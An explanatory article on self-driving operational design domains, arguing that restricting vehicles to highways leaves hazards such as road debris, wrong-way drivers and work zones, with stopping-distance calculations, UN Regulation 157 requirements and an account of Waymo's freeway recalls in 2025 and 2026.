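# Unexpected objects and situations in self-driving: why limiting vehicles to highways does not remove them

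## What is an operational design domain, and what counts as a surprise inside one?

An operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions in which a self-driving vehicle is designed to work, including the roads, speeds, weather and times of day. A company that cannot build a car able to drive anywhere may still be able to build one for dry freeways, a container port or one district of a city. Developers restrict the domain mainly because this makes the vehicle easier to check. Much of the driving software learns from recorded examples, so engineers cannot trace each behaviour back to a written requirement and test it. Koopman and Fratrik point out in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?* (2019) that engineers can at least make sure training and testing cover the relevant conditions. A narrower domain leaves fewer conditions to cover.

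Limiting self-driving vehicles to highways seems promising because highways have few junctions and few pedestrians, and most of the traffic goes the same way. Ladders still fall off vans there, and people occasionally walk along the road at night. Such an object or situation counts as a surprise here if it appears inside the operational design domain (ODD), the developers made no provision for it, and the system handles it wrongly or gets it right only by luck.

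### Who is driving

The field takes its vocabulary from *J3016* (2021), a standard published by the vehicle engineering body SAE International. It sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, and most of the argument about highways concerns Levels 2, 3 and 4. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed while a human supervises at all times, so it is driver assistance, however capable it seems. A Level 3 system does the whole driving task inside its operational design domain (ODD), including watching the road. The person behind the wheel may stop supervising but must take over on request, and the system must keep driving for at least several seconds after asking. A Level 4 system cannot rely on a person to take over. When it cannot continue a trip, it brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that may be on the shoulder or in the lane. Levels 3 and above count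 as automated driving systems. Only Level 5, which would work anywhere, has no ODD limits.

The level of automation determines who deals with a surprise. In one of SAE International's examples, a Level 3 system for freeway traffic jams reaches a crash scene and hands over to the human, who steers around it. In another, a Level 4 vehicle stops because an object in its lane appears too large to drive over. A remote human assistant looks through the vehicle's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to continue. Both examples end well because the system detected a problem. If the system fails to detect an object, it won't request help, and above Level 2 nobody in the vehicle is responsible for watching for it.

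### What a written ODD contains

In June 2023 the California DMV (2023), the state's motor-vehicle regulator, allowed Mercedes-Benz to offer a Level 3 system called DRIVE PILOT, but only on designated highways, in daylight, and at no more than 40 miles per hour. The permit excluded city and county streets, construction zones, flooded roads, heavy rain, heavy fog, and any other weather that would affect the system's performance.

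DRIVE PILOT's operating conditions may have been too narrow. Mercedes left the system out of its refreshed S-Class in January 2026, a decision that Jacobs, in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*, attributes largely to cost and to how seldom owners could use it. According to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*, the company still plans a version for speeds up to 130 km/h and for more kinds of weather, but it has not named a date.

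The driverless taxi company Waymo is at the other extreme. Its *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), a filing with California regulators, covers freeways, highways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and driveways, at all speed limits and all hours. It permits driverless operation in all rain and fog, and excludes it only when snow or ice has built up widely on the road. A map marks the permitted area, and the company may tighten the limits at certain times or around certain road features.

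Neither description has an entry for objects, and better drafting would not have fixed this. An operator can avoid driving at night or in snow by checking the time and the forecast, but nobody can establish before departure that no ladder will fall off a van. If Mercedes had added "no debris" to its conditions, the car would still have had to detect debris to recognise that it had left its ODD, and detecting debris is most of the problem. Koopman and Fratrik likewise say that, for every aspect of the ODD, developers must ensure either that the system operates safely or that it can recognise and mitigate an excursion beyond the boundary.

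Even ordinary boundaries can require a system to assess, while driving, whether it is still inside its ODD. SAE International describes a Level 3 highway system whose ODD requires clearly visible lane lines. If the lines fade briefly, the system continues, using a digital map or the vehicle in front as a guide, but if they stay faded for longer, it asks the human to take over.

### From sensors to a planned path

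A self-driving car can miss an object while turning sensor data into driving decisions. Suppose the car is following a truck on a freeway. Cameras record colour and texture, lidar (a laser scanner) measures the distance to surfaces, and radar measures distance and speed even in bad weather. Perception software reduces these signals to a box around the truck, the label "truck", a position, a velocity, and the drivable area around it. In the classical design described in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), prediction software then forecasts where each detected object will go over the next several seconds. A planner chooses a path that stays within the drivable area and keeps clear of the forecast positions, and a controller turns the path into steering, throttle and braking.

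In this design the planner works from the list of objects and the map of free space, not from the camera image. Kapse (2026) notes in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* that an object detector typically passes on only a box and a class label. The rest of the scene is lost at that step, and a mistake made there affects every later step. If a ladder is missing from the list and the map shows its location as free space, the planner will choose the same path as it would on an empty road.

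Mislabelling an object can do as much harm as missing it, because the driving software usually relies on the label to predict how the object will move. If the software labels a pedestrian as a traffic cone, it will predict that the pedestrian will stay still.

The free-space map offers some protection. Lidar pulses bounce off a ladder whether or not the software has a category for ladders, and enough returns can mark that patch of road as blocked. Developers have to choose how many returns are enough. Koopman and Fratrik mention bouncing drink cans, steel bridge joints, dust clouds and falling leaves as causes of false alarms, and a car that brakes hard for a leaf on a freeway is dangerous. Developers therefore filter out weak signals, some of which come from real obstacles.

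Information can also be lost after a sensor has picked it up. Madala and Do, in *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), imagine a car whose software gives its cameras priority over its lidar. The lidar detects a pedestrian but the camera software does not, and the planner relies on the camera result.

Some systems are now "end-to-end", meaning that a single network is trained to turn sensor signals into driving commands without producing a list of objects in between. Hybrids keep parts of both designs. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that the classical chain still dominates deployment, though hybrids are appearing in industry. Waymo's hybrid, described in its *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), produces objects, semantic attributes and road elements in addition to its learned internal representations, partly so that other software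 can check the driving as it happens. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, one module quickly separates the scene into dozens of objects, while a vision-language model processes the scene as a whole.

Such designs let more of the scene influence the path, which should help, but they still depend on training examples. A network that imitates human drivers learns only from their recorded driving, and Kapse considers it nearly impossible for the recordings to cover every scenario.

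### Four kinds of surprise

A ladder on the road is an unknown object for a detector trained on vehicles and people. The detector has no category for ladders, so it either assigns the ladder to one of its existing categories or treats it as background.

A familiar kind of object can also look unfamiliar, such as a stranded motorist in a yellow raincoat beside a broken-down car. Koopman reports in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026) that his team found an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones. As with the ladder, the planner may get a missing or wrong entry. More pictures of people in raincoats would probably fix this problem, but they would not help the system detect ladders.

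When known objects appear in a new combination, every entry in the list can be correct. Koopman gives the example of a person, a pole and a stop sign. If the pole stands in the ground and a pedestrian is resting a hand on it, the car should stop, let the pedestrian cross if they want to, and go. If the person is a road worker holding the pole, as at roadworks on a two-lane highway, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow". The boxes and labels are nearly identical in the two scenes. The scenes differ in whether the pole touches the ground, what the person is wearing, and whether there are roadworks nearby, which may be around the next bend.

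Human drivers do not always figure out such situations either. Koopman once saw a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road, and slowed down only because something about the scene felt off. The dog was on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash that was stretched across the car's path and too thin to see.

A known object behaving in a new way is a problem for prediction more than for detection. The standard highway example is a car driving towards oncoming traffic. The detector may box and label the car perfectly and measure its speed to within a fraction of a metre per second, but the forecast of its path can still be wrong if nearly every car in the training data kept to its own side. At least one developer has started to provide for this case. Waymo (2026) has shown a simulation that starts from a real event and in which its software evades a wrong-way vehicle.

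The four kinds of surprise can overlap. A truck lying on its side looks unfamiliar and also isn't behaving as trucks normally do. It still helps to ask which kinds a safety measure addresses, because a better detector can deal with the ladder and the raincoat without helping with the road worker or the wrong-way driver.

### Trying to list everything

In a 2019 workshop paper, Koopman and Fratrik tried to list what developers should consider in advance. They thought the usual ODD descriptions were simplistic. US federal guidance from 2017 named road types, geography, speed, weather and "other domain constraints", and in their experience of real projects, most of the work involved those other constraints.

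Their list has fifty headings in four categories: the ODD itself, objects and events, the vehicle's own manoeuvres, and faults. The ODD headings include the slope and camber of the road, glare, electromagnetic interference, lanes that change direction by time of day, temporary traffic rules for a hurricane evacuation, and regional variations such as blue stop signs. The objects include washed-out bridges, downed power lines, funeral processions, draft animals, cargo spilling in traffic, and low-flying aircraft. The events include people directing traffic, attempted carjackings, and things that don't move when expected to. The faults include smashed insects on a sensor and a camera misaligned by a bent bracket.

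Koopman and Fratrik want developers to address every combination of conditions across the four axes, either by declaring it outside the intended use or by ensuring that the system handles it. Taking one heading from each axis gives 8 × 17 × 4 × 21, or 11,424 combinations. Many of those would be meaningless, but a single heading can cover many conditions. "Temporary obstacles", for example, includes spills, floods, landslides, overhanging branches and more. Developers can't exclude combinations just because they are unlikely, since in a large fleet unlikely things happen to some vehicle quite often. Koopman and Fratrik also warn that a combination can be dangerous even when engineers have dealt with each of its parts separately.

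The two researchers call their list "almost certainly incomplete" and add that handling every item on it correctly would still not establish that a vehicle is safe. They do see a benefit in limiting the ODD, because the vehicle will then not have to handle every item. A truck restricted to freeways does not need to handle street dining, for example, but it still needs to handle spilled cargo.

Engineers have had more systematic ways to write ODDs since 2019. iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles* summarises an international standard that provides a hierarchical scheme for specifying both static and dynamic conditions. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that the United Nations body for vehicle rules adopted a regulation for driverless systems on 24 June 2026. Under a draft of the UN's rules, manufacturers were to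 describe other road users and the traffic context as well as roads and weather, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A good template keeps engineers from forgetting conditions the industry already knows about, which was also the stated purpose of Koopman and Fratrik's list, but it cannot include conditions that nobody has thought of.

### Edge cases

Koopman defines an edge case as anything the training data lack or contain too little of, whether or not people find it unusual. It may be a strange object, a new combination of ordinary ones, or something common that was absent when and where the developers collected their data, such as a heavy parka if they recorded in summer, or a high-visibility vest if their cars kept away from construction zones. In everyday use, the term means something rare or extreme, and Koopman complains that companies use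 it to suggest that a driverless car's embarrassing incident hardly matters.

Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, formally define such a surprise as a "corner case". Let P be the distribution of sensor readings and labels in the training data. A new reading x with correct label y is a corner case if and only if P(x, y) ≈ 0. They distinguish two types. In a semantic corner case, the scene as a whole looks normal but part of it shows an object missing from the training data, like the ladder. In a covariate corner case, the objects are familiar but the whole image has changed, as in fog. Taken literally, the definition would make almost every new image a corner case, since no two are identical, so in practice P has to be replaced by an estimate of how close the new image is to the training images. The definition also applies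 to only one moment at a time. They leave cases that depend on how a scene unfolds, which often include a driver heading the wrong way, to later work.

Defining the term by the data clears up some confusion. Schmidt and colleagues observe that one earlier classification listed the traffic jam as an anomaly, yet the Level 3 systems from BMW and Mercedes operated only in traffic jams. Under this definition, an edge case can also stop being one once developers add enough examples of it to the training set.

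Koopman goes further and holds that any mistake by an automated vehicle, equipment defects aside, shows by definition that it has met an edge case. That seems too strong. Madala and Do describe a model that detects a pedestrian in one video frame and misses the same pedestrian in the next. One can insist that the second frame must have differed from the training data in some way, but then calling it an edge case doesn't explain the mistake. A surprise also need not cause a mistake, since a system may correctly handle something absent from its training data, and for sound reasons.

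Under this definition, restricting a vehicle to highways can create edge cases. Pedestrians are ordinary, but a developer who collects data only on freeways will record very few of them, so a person walking along the shoulder becomes an edge case.

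## What does limiting a vehicle to highways take away, and what does it leave?

Freeways lack most of the features that make city driving hard to automate. No traffic crosses in front of the vehicle, so the software never has to judge a gap for a turn or predict whether someone will run a red light. Pedestrians and cyclists are rare because the law usually bans them, and a median or barrier separates the two directions of travel. Nearly everything that moves is a motor vehicle going the same way at a similar speed. Over the next few seconds, each vehicle will almost certainly keep its lane, change lanes, speed up or slow down, so the prediction software has far fewer possibilities to consider than it would for a child beside a parked van.

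Highways are also easier to learn in advance. *Our Nation's Highways 2026* (2026), a statistical summary from the US Federal Highway Administration, lists 48,830 miles of Interstates, the national freeway network, which is just over 1% of the 4.2 million miles of American road. Its death counts and rates imply that the Interstates carry about a quarter of all travel. A developer could map every lane and ramp of such a network, and drive it repeatedly, with a small fraction of the effort needed for the other 99%.

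Freeways also have a good safety record. In 2024 the Interstates had 0.57 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, compared with 0.89 on local roads and 1.19 on all roads. The figure for all roads includes the Interstates. Without them it is about 1.4, so the Interstates had about 60% fewer deaths per vehicle mile than other roads. Including freeways outside the Interstate system makes little difference. According to FHWA's *Persons Fatally Injured in Motor Vehicle Crashes* (2025), 5,072 people died on Interstates in 2023 and 1,646 on other freeways and expressways, together about 16% of the 40,901 road deaths that year.

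These rates describe roads on which humans do nearly all the driving. They count deaths, so they leave out every ladder that a driver saw in time and steered around. Freeways may be safe partly because people cope well with the unexpected things they find there, and software that copes less well would not have the same low rate. The figures are good evidence that freeways have fewer deadly conflicts, but much weaker evidence that they have few surprises.

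### What an operator cannot check beforehand

A company can limit its cars to one freeway, in daylight and dry weather, but it can't control how another driver ties down a mattress. The features that make a freeway simple also depend on other people's behavior. A drunk driver can enter by an exit ramp and travel against traffic, and passengers can climb out of a car that has broken down. Some deer get past the fences, and the map becomes inaccurate when a road crew sets out cones. In each case the vehicle is still on a permitted road at a permitted speed and hour, so no condition in the usual ODD description requires it to stop driving.

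Conditions that are each permitted can also be dangerous together. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of moderate rain, a curved road, dense traffic and sudden braking. An ODD that sets separate limits for rain, curvature and traffic would allow all four at once.

### Debris

Debris was involved in about 53,000 police-reported crashes a year in the United States from 2018 through 2023, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *The Safety Impact of Road Debris* (2025). These crashes resulted in an average of 5,467 injuries and 72 deaths a year. The figures cover all types of road. National crash databases do not specifically record debris, so the foundation's researchers read 901 Michigan police reports on crashes that might have involved debris, determined how often they did, and applied those proportions to the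 national data. The estimate of deaths has a 95% confidence interval of 55 to 89, but the error could be larger if police in other states fill in their reports differently.

Debris crashes seem to be disproportionately common on highways. Cook (2016), in *New Study Shows Risks of Road Debris in Highway Crashes*, cited an earlier study by the foundation, which found that these crashes were about four times more likely to occur on a major highway. The earlier study used a different method and far fewer crash reports, so the ratio is only a rough guide. If it still holds, limiting a vehicle to highways makes debris a larger share of the hazards it meets.

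The debris in the Michigan reports is also varied. Tyres were the most common item, with 68 cases among the 426 reports that the researchers sorted by type. Mattresses or box springs appeared seven times, sofas six times and kayaks five. The reports also mention a child's playhouse, a chicken coop, a cattle trough and a golf cart in tow. In 74 of the reports, the police listed the debris as unknown. A developer can collect plenty of pictures of tyres, but may not think to collect pictures of rarer objects such as chicken coops.

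Detecting an object may not be enough, because the right response depends on what it is. Vehicles that crashed after avoiding an object accounted for 11% of debris crashes but 49% of the deaths, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety. Its totals imply that such a crash was nearly eight times as likely to kill someone as one in which a vehicle hit the debris or the debris hit it. Part of the difference may come from drivers swerving harder for larger objects, and the figures leave out swerves that didn't end in a crash. Still, the foundation advises that hitting debris is sometimes less dangerous than a sudden evasive manoeuvre. A system that marks a patch of road as blocked, without identifying whether the obstacle is a cardboard box or a concrete block, has little basis for deciding whether to hit it or avoid it.

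### Wrong-way drivers, people and animals

A car travelling the wrong way is a familiar object behaving in an unfamiliar way, and it kills far more people than debris does. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Fatal Wrong-Way Crashes on Divided Highways, United States, 2014–2023* (2026) counts 278 fatal wrong-way crashes in 2014 and 520 in 2023. The 2023 crashes killed 699 people, and the ten-year total was 5,730. The count includes some divided arterial roads and ramps as well as freeways, but it excludes vehicles that crossed the median just before the impact, which an oncoming automated vehicle would also have to handle.

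Wrong-way driving accounts for 699 deaths and debris for 72, which suggests that better object detection would leave the deadlier problem largely unsolved. These figures don't measure how often a vehicle will meet each hazard. Debris crashes are far more numerous, but most injure nobody, and the wrong-way count includes only fatal crashes. A developer would therefore work on debris first when ranking problems by number of incidents, but on wrong-way drivers when ranking them by deaths.

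Limits other than road type can reduce the danger from wrong-way drivers. Roughly 70% of these drivers had a blood alcohol level above 0.08 g/dL, the legal limit in nearly every state, and about 81% of the fatal wrong-way crashes happened in the dark. A daylight-only ODD such as DRIVE PILOT's therefore avoids much of this danger, although 16% of the wrong-way drivers crashed in daylight. Automated trucks that run through the night would be exposed to most of it. Large trucks and buses were only 1.5% of the wrong-way vehicles, but 16% of the vehicles travelling in the right direction in the same crashes.

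Neither total includes people on foot or live animals, because the debris study excluded them. The people may be stranded motorists, survivors of an earlier crash, tow-truck operators or police officers. Many will be standing close to a damaged or stationary vehicle that partly hides them.

### Road crews

Roadworks weaken the argument that relies on mapped road geometry, because a crew can close a lane or send traffic across a painted line overnight. *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) turned dashcam videos of work zones in 17 US cities into simulated scenes and tested several planners on 2,201 of them. The simulator gave each planner the position of every object, so perception could not fail. Replaying the human driver's route scored above 90 in every scene. The best planner, a learned one with a rule-based safety check, averaged 57.5, and the purely learned planners averaged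 between 17.7 and 32.7. All the planners had trouble making the lane changes that the temporary layout required.

The permanent map seems to have been part of the problem. The best planner takes the centre lines of the mapped lanes as input, which helps in ordinary driving but draws it back towards a lane closed by cones. When Ghosh and colleagues stopped penalising planners for entering mapped lanes that the human driver had not used, the best planner's score rose to 68.8.

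The test was hard for the planners because they had trained on ordinary driving, most had never seen the work-zone scenes, and the videos were not confined to freeways. Commercial systems may well do better, though in 2026 Ghosh and colleagues described work zones as a persistent failure for them too. The experiment does show that a vehicle can have a correct list of every cone and barrel and still not work out where it should drive.

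### Stopping distance at freeway speed

Speed makes each of these surprises harder to handle. The distance a vehicle needs in order to stop is

d = vt + v²/2a

where v is its speed, t is the delay between the obstacle becoming detectable and the brakes taking effect, and a is the rate of deceleration. The first term is the distance covered before braking starts and the second is the braking distance. The table uses illustrative values: a delay of 0.5 seconds, braking at 6 m/s² for a car on a dry road, and 3 m/s² for a loaded truck. Its last column gives the angle that an object 15 cm high, about the height of a wooden pallet lying flat, spans when seen from the full stopping distance.

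| Vehicle | Speed | Before braking | Braking | Total | Angle of a 15 cm object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 25 mph | 6 m | 10 m | 16 m | 0.5° |
| Car | 65 mph | 15 m | 70 m | 85 m | 0.1° |
| Truck | 65 mph | 15 m | 141 m | 155 m | 0.06° |

The car at 65 mph is going 2.6 times as fast as the car at 25 mph but needs more than five times the distance to stop, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. It also carries nearly seven times the energy into anything it hits. To stop in time, its software must identify the pallet as a real obstacle while the pallet's height spans a tenth of a degree, about a fifth of the width of the full Moon. A camera with 4,000 pixels spread over a 60-degree view would cover that height with about seven pixels.

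The software also has less time to decide. An object 100 metres ahead is nine seconds away at 25 mph and under three and a half at 65 mph. If the system waits for one more second of video to confirm what the object is, a car at 65 mph travels another 29 metres. *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*, an article on Waymo's freeway service, likewise says that vehicles at these speeds must plan farther ahead and react more quickly.

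Another vehicle often blocks the view of the object from 85 metres away. Suppose the automated car follows two seconds behind a van, and the van swerves at the last moment around a pallet. At 25 mph the gap is 22 metres, which is enough room to stop. At 65 mph the gap is 58 metres, and a car that can only brake will hit the pallet at about 40 mph. A longer gap would help, but in busy traffic other drivers tend to move into it.

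A wrong-way driver is worse because both vehicles are closing the distance. The car in the table takes about 5.3 seconds to stop from 65 mph. In that time, an oncoming car at the same speed covers 155 metres, so the automated car would have to recognise the danger from 240 metres away just to have stopped by the time the other car reached it. Unless the other driver also reacts, braking only reduces the force of the collision, and the automated car has to leave the lane to avoid it.

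### Why stopping is a poor fallback in a fast lane

When an automated vehicle on a quiet street cannot interpret a situation, it can stop and request help. This may annoy the drivers behind, but they are moving slowly and can see it. On a freeway, a vehicle stopped in a lane becomes an unexpected obstacle for other drivers. The truck in the table needs 155 metres to stop if the delay before braking is half a second, and 184 metres if the driver takes a second and a half. A bend, a crest or another truck may hide the stopped vehicle until the driver is closer than that. The passengers may also get out onto the freeway.

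The shoulder is usually a better place to stop than a traffic lane, but a vehicle in an inside lane has to cross other traffic to reach it, perhaps just after the system has detected that its perception of the road may be unreliable. Some bridges and many work zones also have no shoulder.

Slowing down is sometimes a useful compromise when a vehicle is unsure about something ahead. At 45 mph, the car in the table needs 44 metres to stop, about half of what it needs at 65 mph. But a car that slows to 45 mph for every shadow in free-flowing traffic creates a hazard.

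### What UN Regulation 157 requires

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets international rules for automated lane keeping systems on highways. These systems drive the vehicle but can ask the person behind the wheel to take over. The original version, which came into force on 22 January 2021 according to United Nations treaty records, capped the speed at 60 km/h (37 mph). GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) records that a UN forum adopted an amendment in June 2022 raising the cap to 130 km/h (81 mph), and this took effect in January 2023. Both versions allow the systems to operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of travel.

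If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the vehicle must stop wherever the risk is lowest in the circumstances. A system limited to 60 km/h may stop in its own lane if it cannot change lanes. As a condition of the higher limit, a system approved for higher speeds must be able to change lanes while stopping, so that it can reach a shoulder or a slower lane. It may still stop where it is if nothing better is available.

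Manufacturers must also declare how far ahead their sensors can reliably recognise a target. The minimum is 46 metres for a top speed of 60 km/h, 110 metres for 110 km/h and 150 metres for 130 km/h, assuming braking at 5 m/s². Above 60 km/h, these distances leave roughly half a second before the brakes must take effect, the same delay as in the table above. The prescribed tests of forward range use motorcycle and pedestrian targets, so a system could pass them without being shown to recognise a pallet at 150 metres.

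A separate rule for obstacles requires the system to be able to stop, from any speed up to its maximum, before reaching a stationary vehicle, a stationary road user or a blocked lane. The track tests include a target that represents a blocked lane, and an obstacle that comes into view only when the vehicle in front swerves. In another test, the vehicle must not brake harder than 5 m/s² for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid or a small branch. Testing for both missed obstacles and needless braking is sensible, but the tests use only a handful of objects. Approval authorities choose the detailed test parameters and may add tests of their own.

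The requirements are looser for people and for wrong-way drivers. When the vehicle is travelling at 60 km/h or less, the system must avoid hitting a pedestrian who walks across its path in plain view at up to 5 km/h. At higher vehicle speeds, it must have strategies to reduce the chance of a collision. If another vehicle comes towards it in its own lane, it must try to lessen the effects of a crash. Tests with wrong-way drivers, with workers directing traffic, and with pedestrians crossing in front of a faster vehicle are optional, and an authority may assess these cases by simulation or from documents instead.

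The United Nations text lists a load falling from a truck, along with roadworks, among the unplanned events that require the system to ask the driver to take over. The driver then normally has at least ten seconds to respond before the automatic stop begins. At 65 mph the vehicle covers 290 metres in ten seconds, so the request is of little use for a load that lands 85 metres ahead. The system has to brake or steer around the load without the driver's help, and a separate clause on emergency manoeuvres requires it to try.

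In situations that the specific clauses don't cover, the system must perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could. This standard covers the chicken coop in principle, but the manufacturer has to convince an assessor that the system would meet it for objects and events that neither of them has listed.

The original 60 km/h version combined the simplest roads with speeds close to those of city traffic. By the table's values, a car needs about 31 metres to stop at 60 km/h and about 127 metres at 130 km/h. Much of the early version's margin for error therefore came from its speed cap. Such a cap is hard to keep if customers want to use the system whenever they are on a highway. DRIVE PILOT had a similar cap in California, and its owners could seldom use the system. Without a low speed cap, limiting a vehicle to highways still reduces how many kinds of surprise it will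 meet, but the remaining ones have worse consequences and leave less time to respond.

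## What went wrong when driverless taxis began using freeways?

Waymo had driven passengers around cities for years before it offered the public freeway trips. These began on 12 November 2025 in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix, as Baron reported in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. Shortly before the launch, co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master". Co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana said freeways have different edge cases, and engineering director Pierre Kreitmann said construction and police activity can differ there. A year after the launch, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways because they kept entering construction zones. One car had also tried to overtake a police roadblock.

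So the company had considered both hazards before it started. But a category such as "construction" covers many arrangements of signs, cones and vehicles, and engineers who plan for the category can still miss the arrangement a car meets on a given night.

Problems on freeways began before the launch. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a rainy Saturday in October 2025 when a routing error sent a Waymo onto US 101, just south of the Golden Gate Bridge. The company had not qualified that car for freeways. It stopped in the right lane about 30 metres past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got around it safely. After a little over two minutes, an SUV steering around the Waymo collided with a pickup truck in the next lane, and the pickup went through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the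 pickup complained of back pain. The Waymo had stopped because the routing error took it outside its ODD and it could not continue, not because anything on the road had confused it. The same stop would probably have been harmless on a quiet street.

### Closed ramps in Phoenix

On 11 April 2026 a Waymo in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a freeway construction zone, and on 19 April five more cars made the same kind of mistake. Waymo described these events in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Manufacturers must file such a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, when they recall vehicles for a safety defect. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events on 20 April. It restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars detect and respond to closures.

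A closure sign is an ordinary object, and any developer of road vehicles would collect pictures of it. But the ramp looks the same as on other days and the permanent map shows it as open, so the software has to connect the sign to that particular ramp and let it override the map. Waymo reported only that the cars "did not recognize" the signs, which could mean that the perception software missed them, or that it detected them but the rest of the system did not treat the ramp as closed. More training pictures of signs would help with the first problem but would do little for the second.

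Waymo also described the construction zones as pre-planned, so somebody knew about the closures before the cars set off, whereas nobody has advance notice of a ladder falling off a van. A company that receives the schedule in time can mark the ramp as closed on its map, so the car doesn't need to interpret the sign. This is an advantage of a limited road network, but it depends on crews keeping to the schedule and somebody passing it on, and it can't cover emergency closures.

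### A flooded road in San Antonio

The day after the five Phoenix entries, an empty Waymo reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) places the event in San Antonio, Texas, during extreme weather. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impossible to cross, slowed down and kept going. Nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and described the defect as specific to higher-speed roads, where a car might slow for a flooded lane without stopping.

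The car detected the hazard in this case but responded wrongly. Waymo did not explain why the defect affected only faster roads. One plausible reason is that stopping in a fast lane is dangerous. If the developers had made the software less likely to stop at high speed, the car would have avoided many needless stops for puddles but would sometimes have driven into a flood. The right response depends on the water's depth, which is hard to judge from the surface.

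As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the ODD. On the day of the event, it used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude more of the times and places with an elevated risk of flooding on faster roads. This approach suits floods better than debris because a company can check a forecast before it sends out a car. But the restrictions may not have been enough. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Some of those streets, however, may have been slower ones that the recall did not address. NHTSA acknowledged the interim measures but told the company to describe the actual remedy in an amended report.

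### Between the cones in the Bay Area

On 18 May 2026, seven Waymos in the Bay Area drove between cones into adjacent freeway lanes that a construction crew had closed. Waymo said the software had inappropriately prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

A car that failed to recognise the zone would be misreading a combination of familiar objects. A single cone may have fallen off a truck, but a long row of cones closes a lane. The gaps between cones on a fast road are wide enough for a car, so a free-space map that marks only solid obstacles as blocked can show several openings into an empty lane. This can happen even when the car has located and labelled every object correctly.

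The other explanation is about priorities, and it would apply even if the software recognised the zone perfectly. Some planners compare possible paths by adding up penalties:

J(path) = Σ wᵢcᵢ(path)

Here cᵢ measures how badly a path does on one concern, such as closeness to other vehicles, harsh braking or entering a closed lane, and wᵢ is the weight given to that concern. The planner selects the path with the lowest total. Suppose a truck drifts towards the car. Staying in the lane and braking adds up to 30 points, while moving between the cones into the empty closed lane adds up to 20, so the planner selects the closed lane. If the developers raise the penalty for entering the closed lane to 40, the car stays in its lane. If they raise it to 1,000, the car also stays there when the truck is about to hit it and the empty lane is the best way out.

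These numbers are invented, and Waymo has not published how its planner settles such conflicts. Its system is partly learned, so there may be no single weight for an engineer to adjust. But the example shows why forbidding closed lanes would be a poor fix, and why a better cone detector might have made no difference. A conflict of priorities also seems to have contributed to Waymo's earlier school-bus recall, since NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) mentions features designed to keep the cars from impeding buses.

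Elliot Slade told CBS San Francisco that he and his fiancée were riding from San Mateo to San Francisco in May when lanes began to merge and disappear, and that the car sped up despite construction signs, lights and police ahead. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* adds that police chased the car, which eventually left the highway for a residential neighbourhood. This is one frightened passenger's recollection, and it is unclear whether his car was among the seven. His account does fit Waymo's description of the defect, that a car might enter a freeway construction zone and "drive at speed" there.

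### The June recall and the return to freeways

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, and on 8 June its Safety Board decided on a recall. Recall 26E035 covered 3,871 fifth-generation cars capable of driverless freeway trips. Waymo owns them all, so the recall required no garage visits. The company installed new software and changed its operating procedures.

In the version of the report that NHTSA received on 17 June, Waymo promised little more than better performance in and around construction zones. In the amended version of 2 July, it said the new software was meant to recognise freeway construction zones more reliably and give them more appropriate priority over other freeway hazards. These changes match the two explanations for the May entries. The software would also slow the car when it detected that the car might already be in a construction zone. This helps even after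 the car has entered one by mistake, because a slower car needs much less room to stop. Waymo also changed its procedures for finding planned closures and gave its remote staff more ability to assist a car that had entered one.

Waymo started installing the software on 16 June, began to resume freeway operations on 25 June, and had updated every driverless vehicle by 29 June. Freeway service returned later, starting in Phoenix on 29 July, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). In the five weeks after 25 June, the cars were presumably driving on freeways without public riders, which would have given the company some chance to check the repair. The number of construction zones they met in that time is unknown.

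### Eleven more closed lanes

The repair did not end the problem. Waymos were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November 2026, and in three more on 9 November. These figures come from Waymo's documents for its next freeway recall, 26E086, as summarised in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

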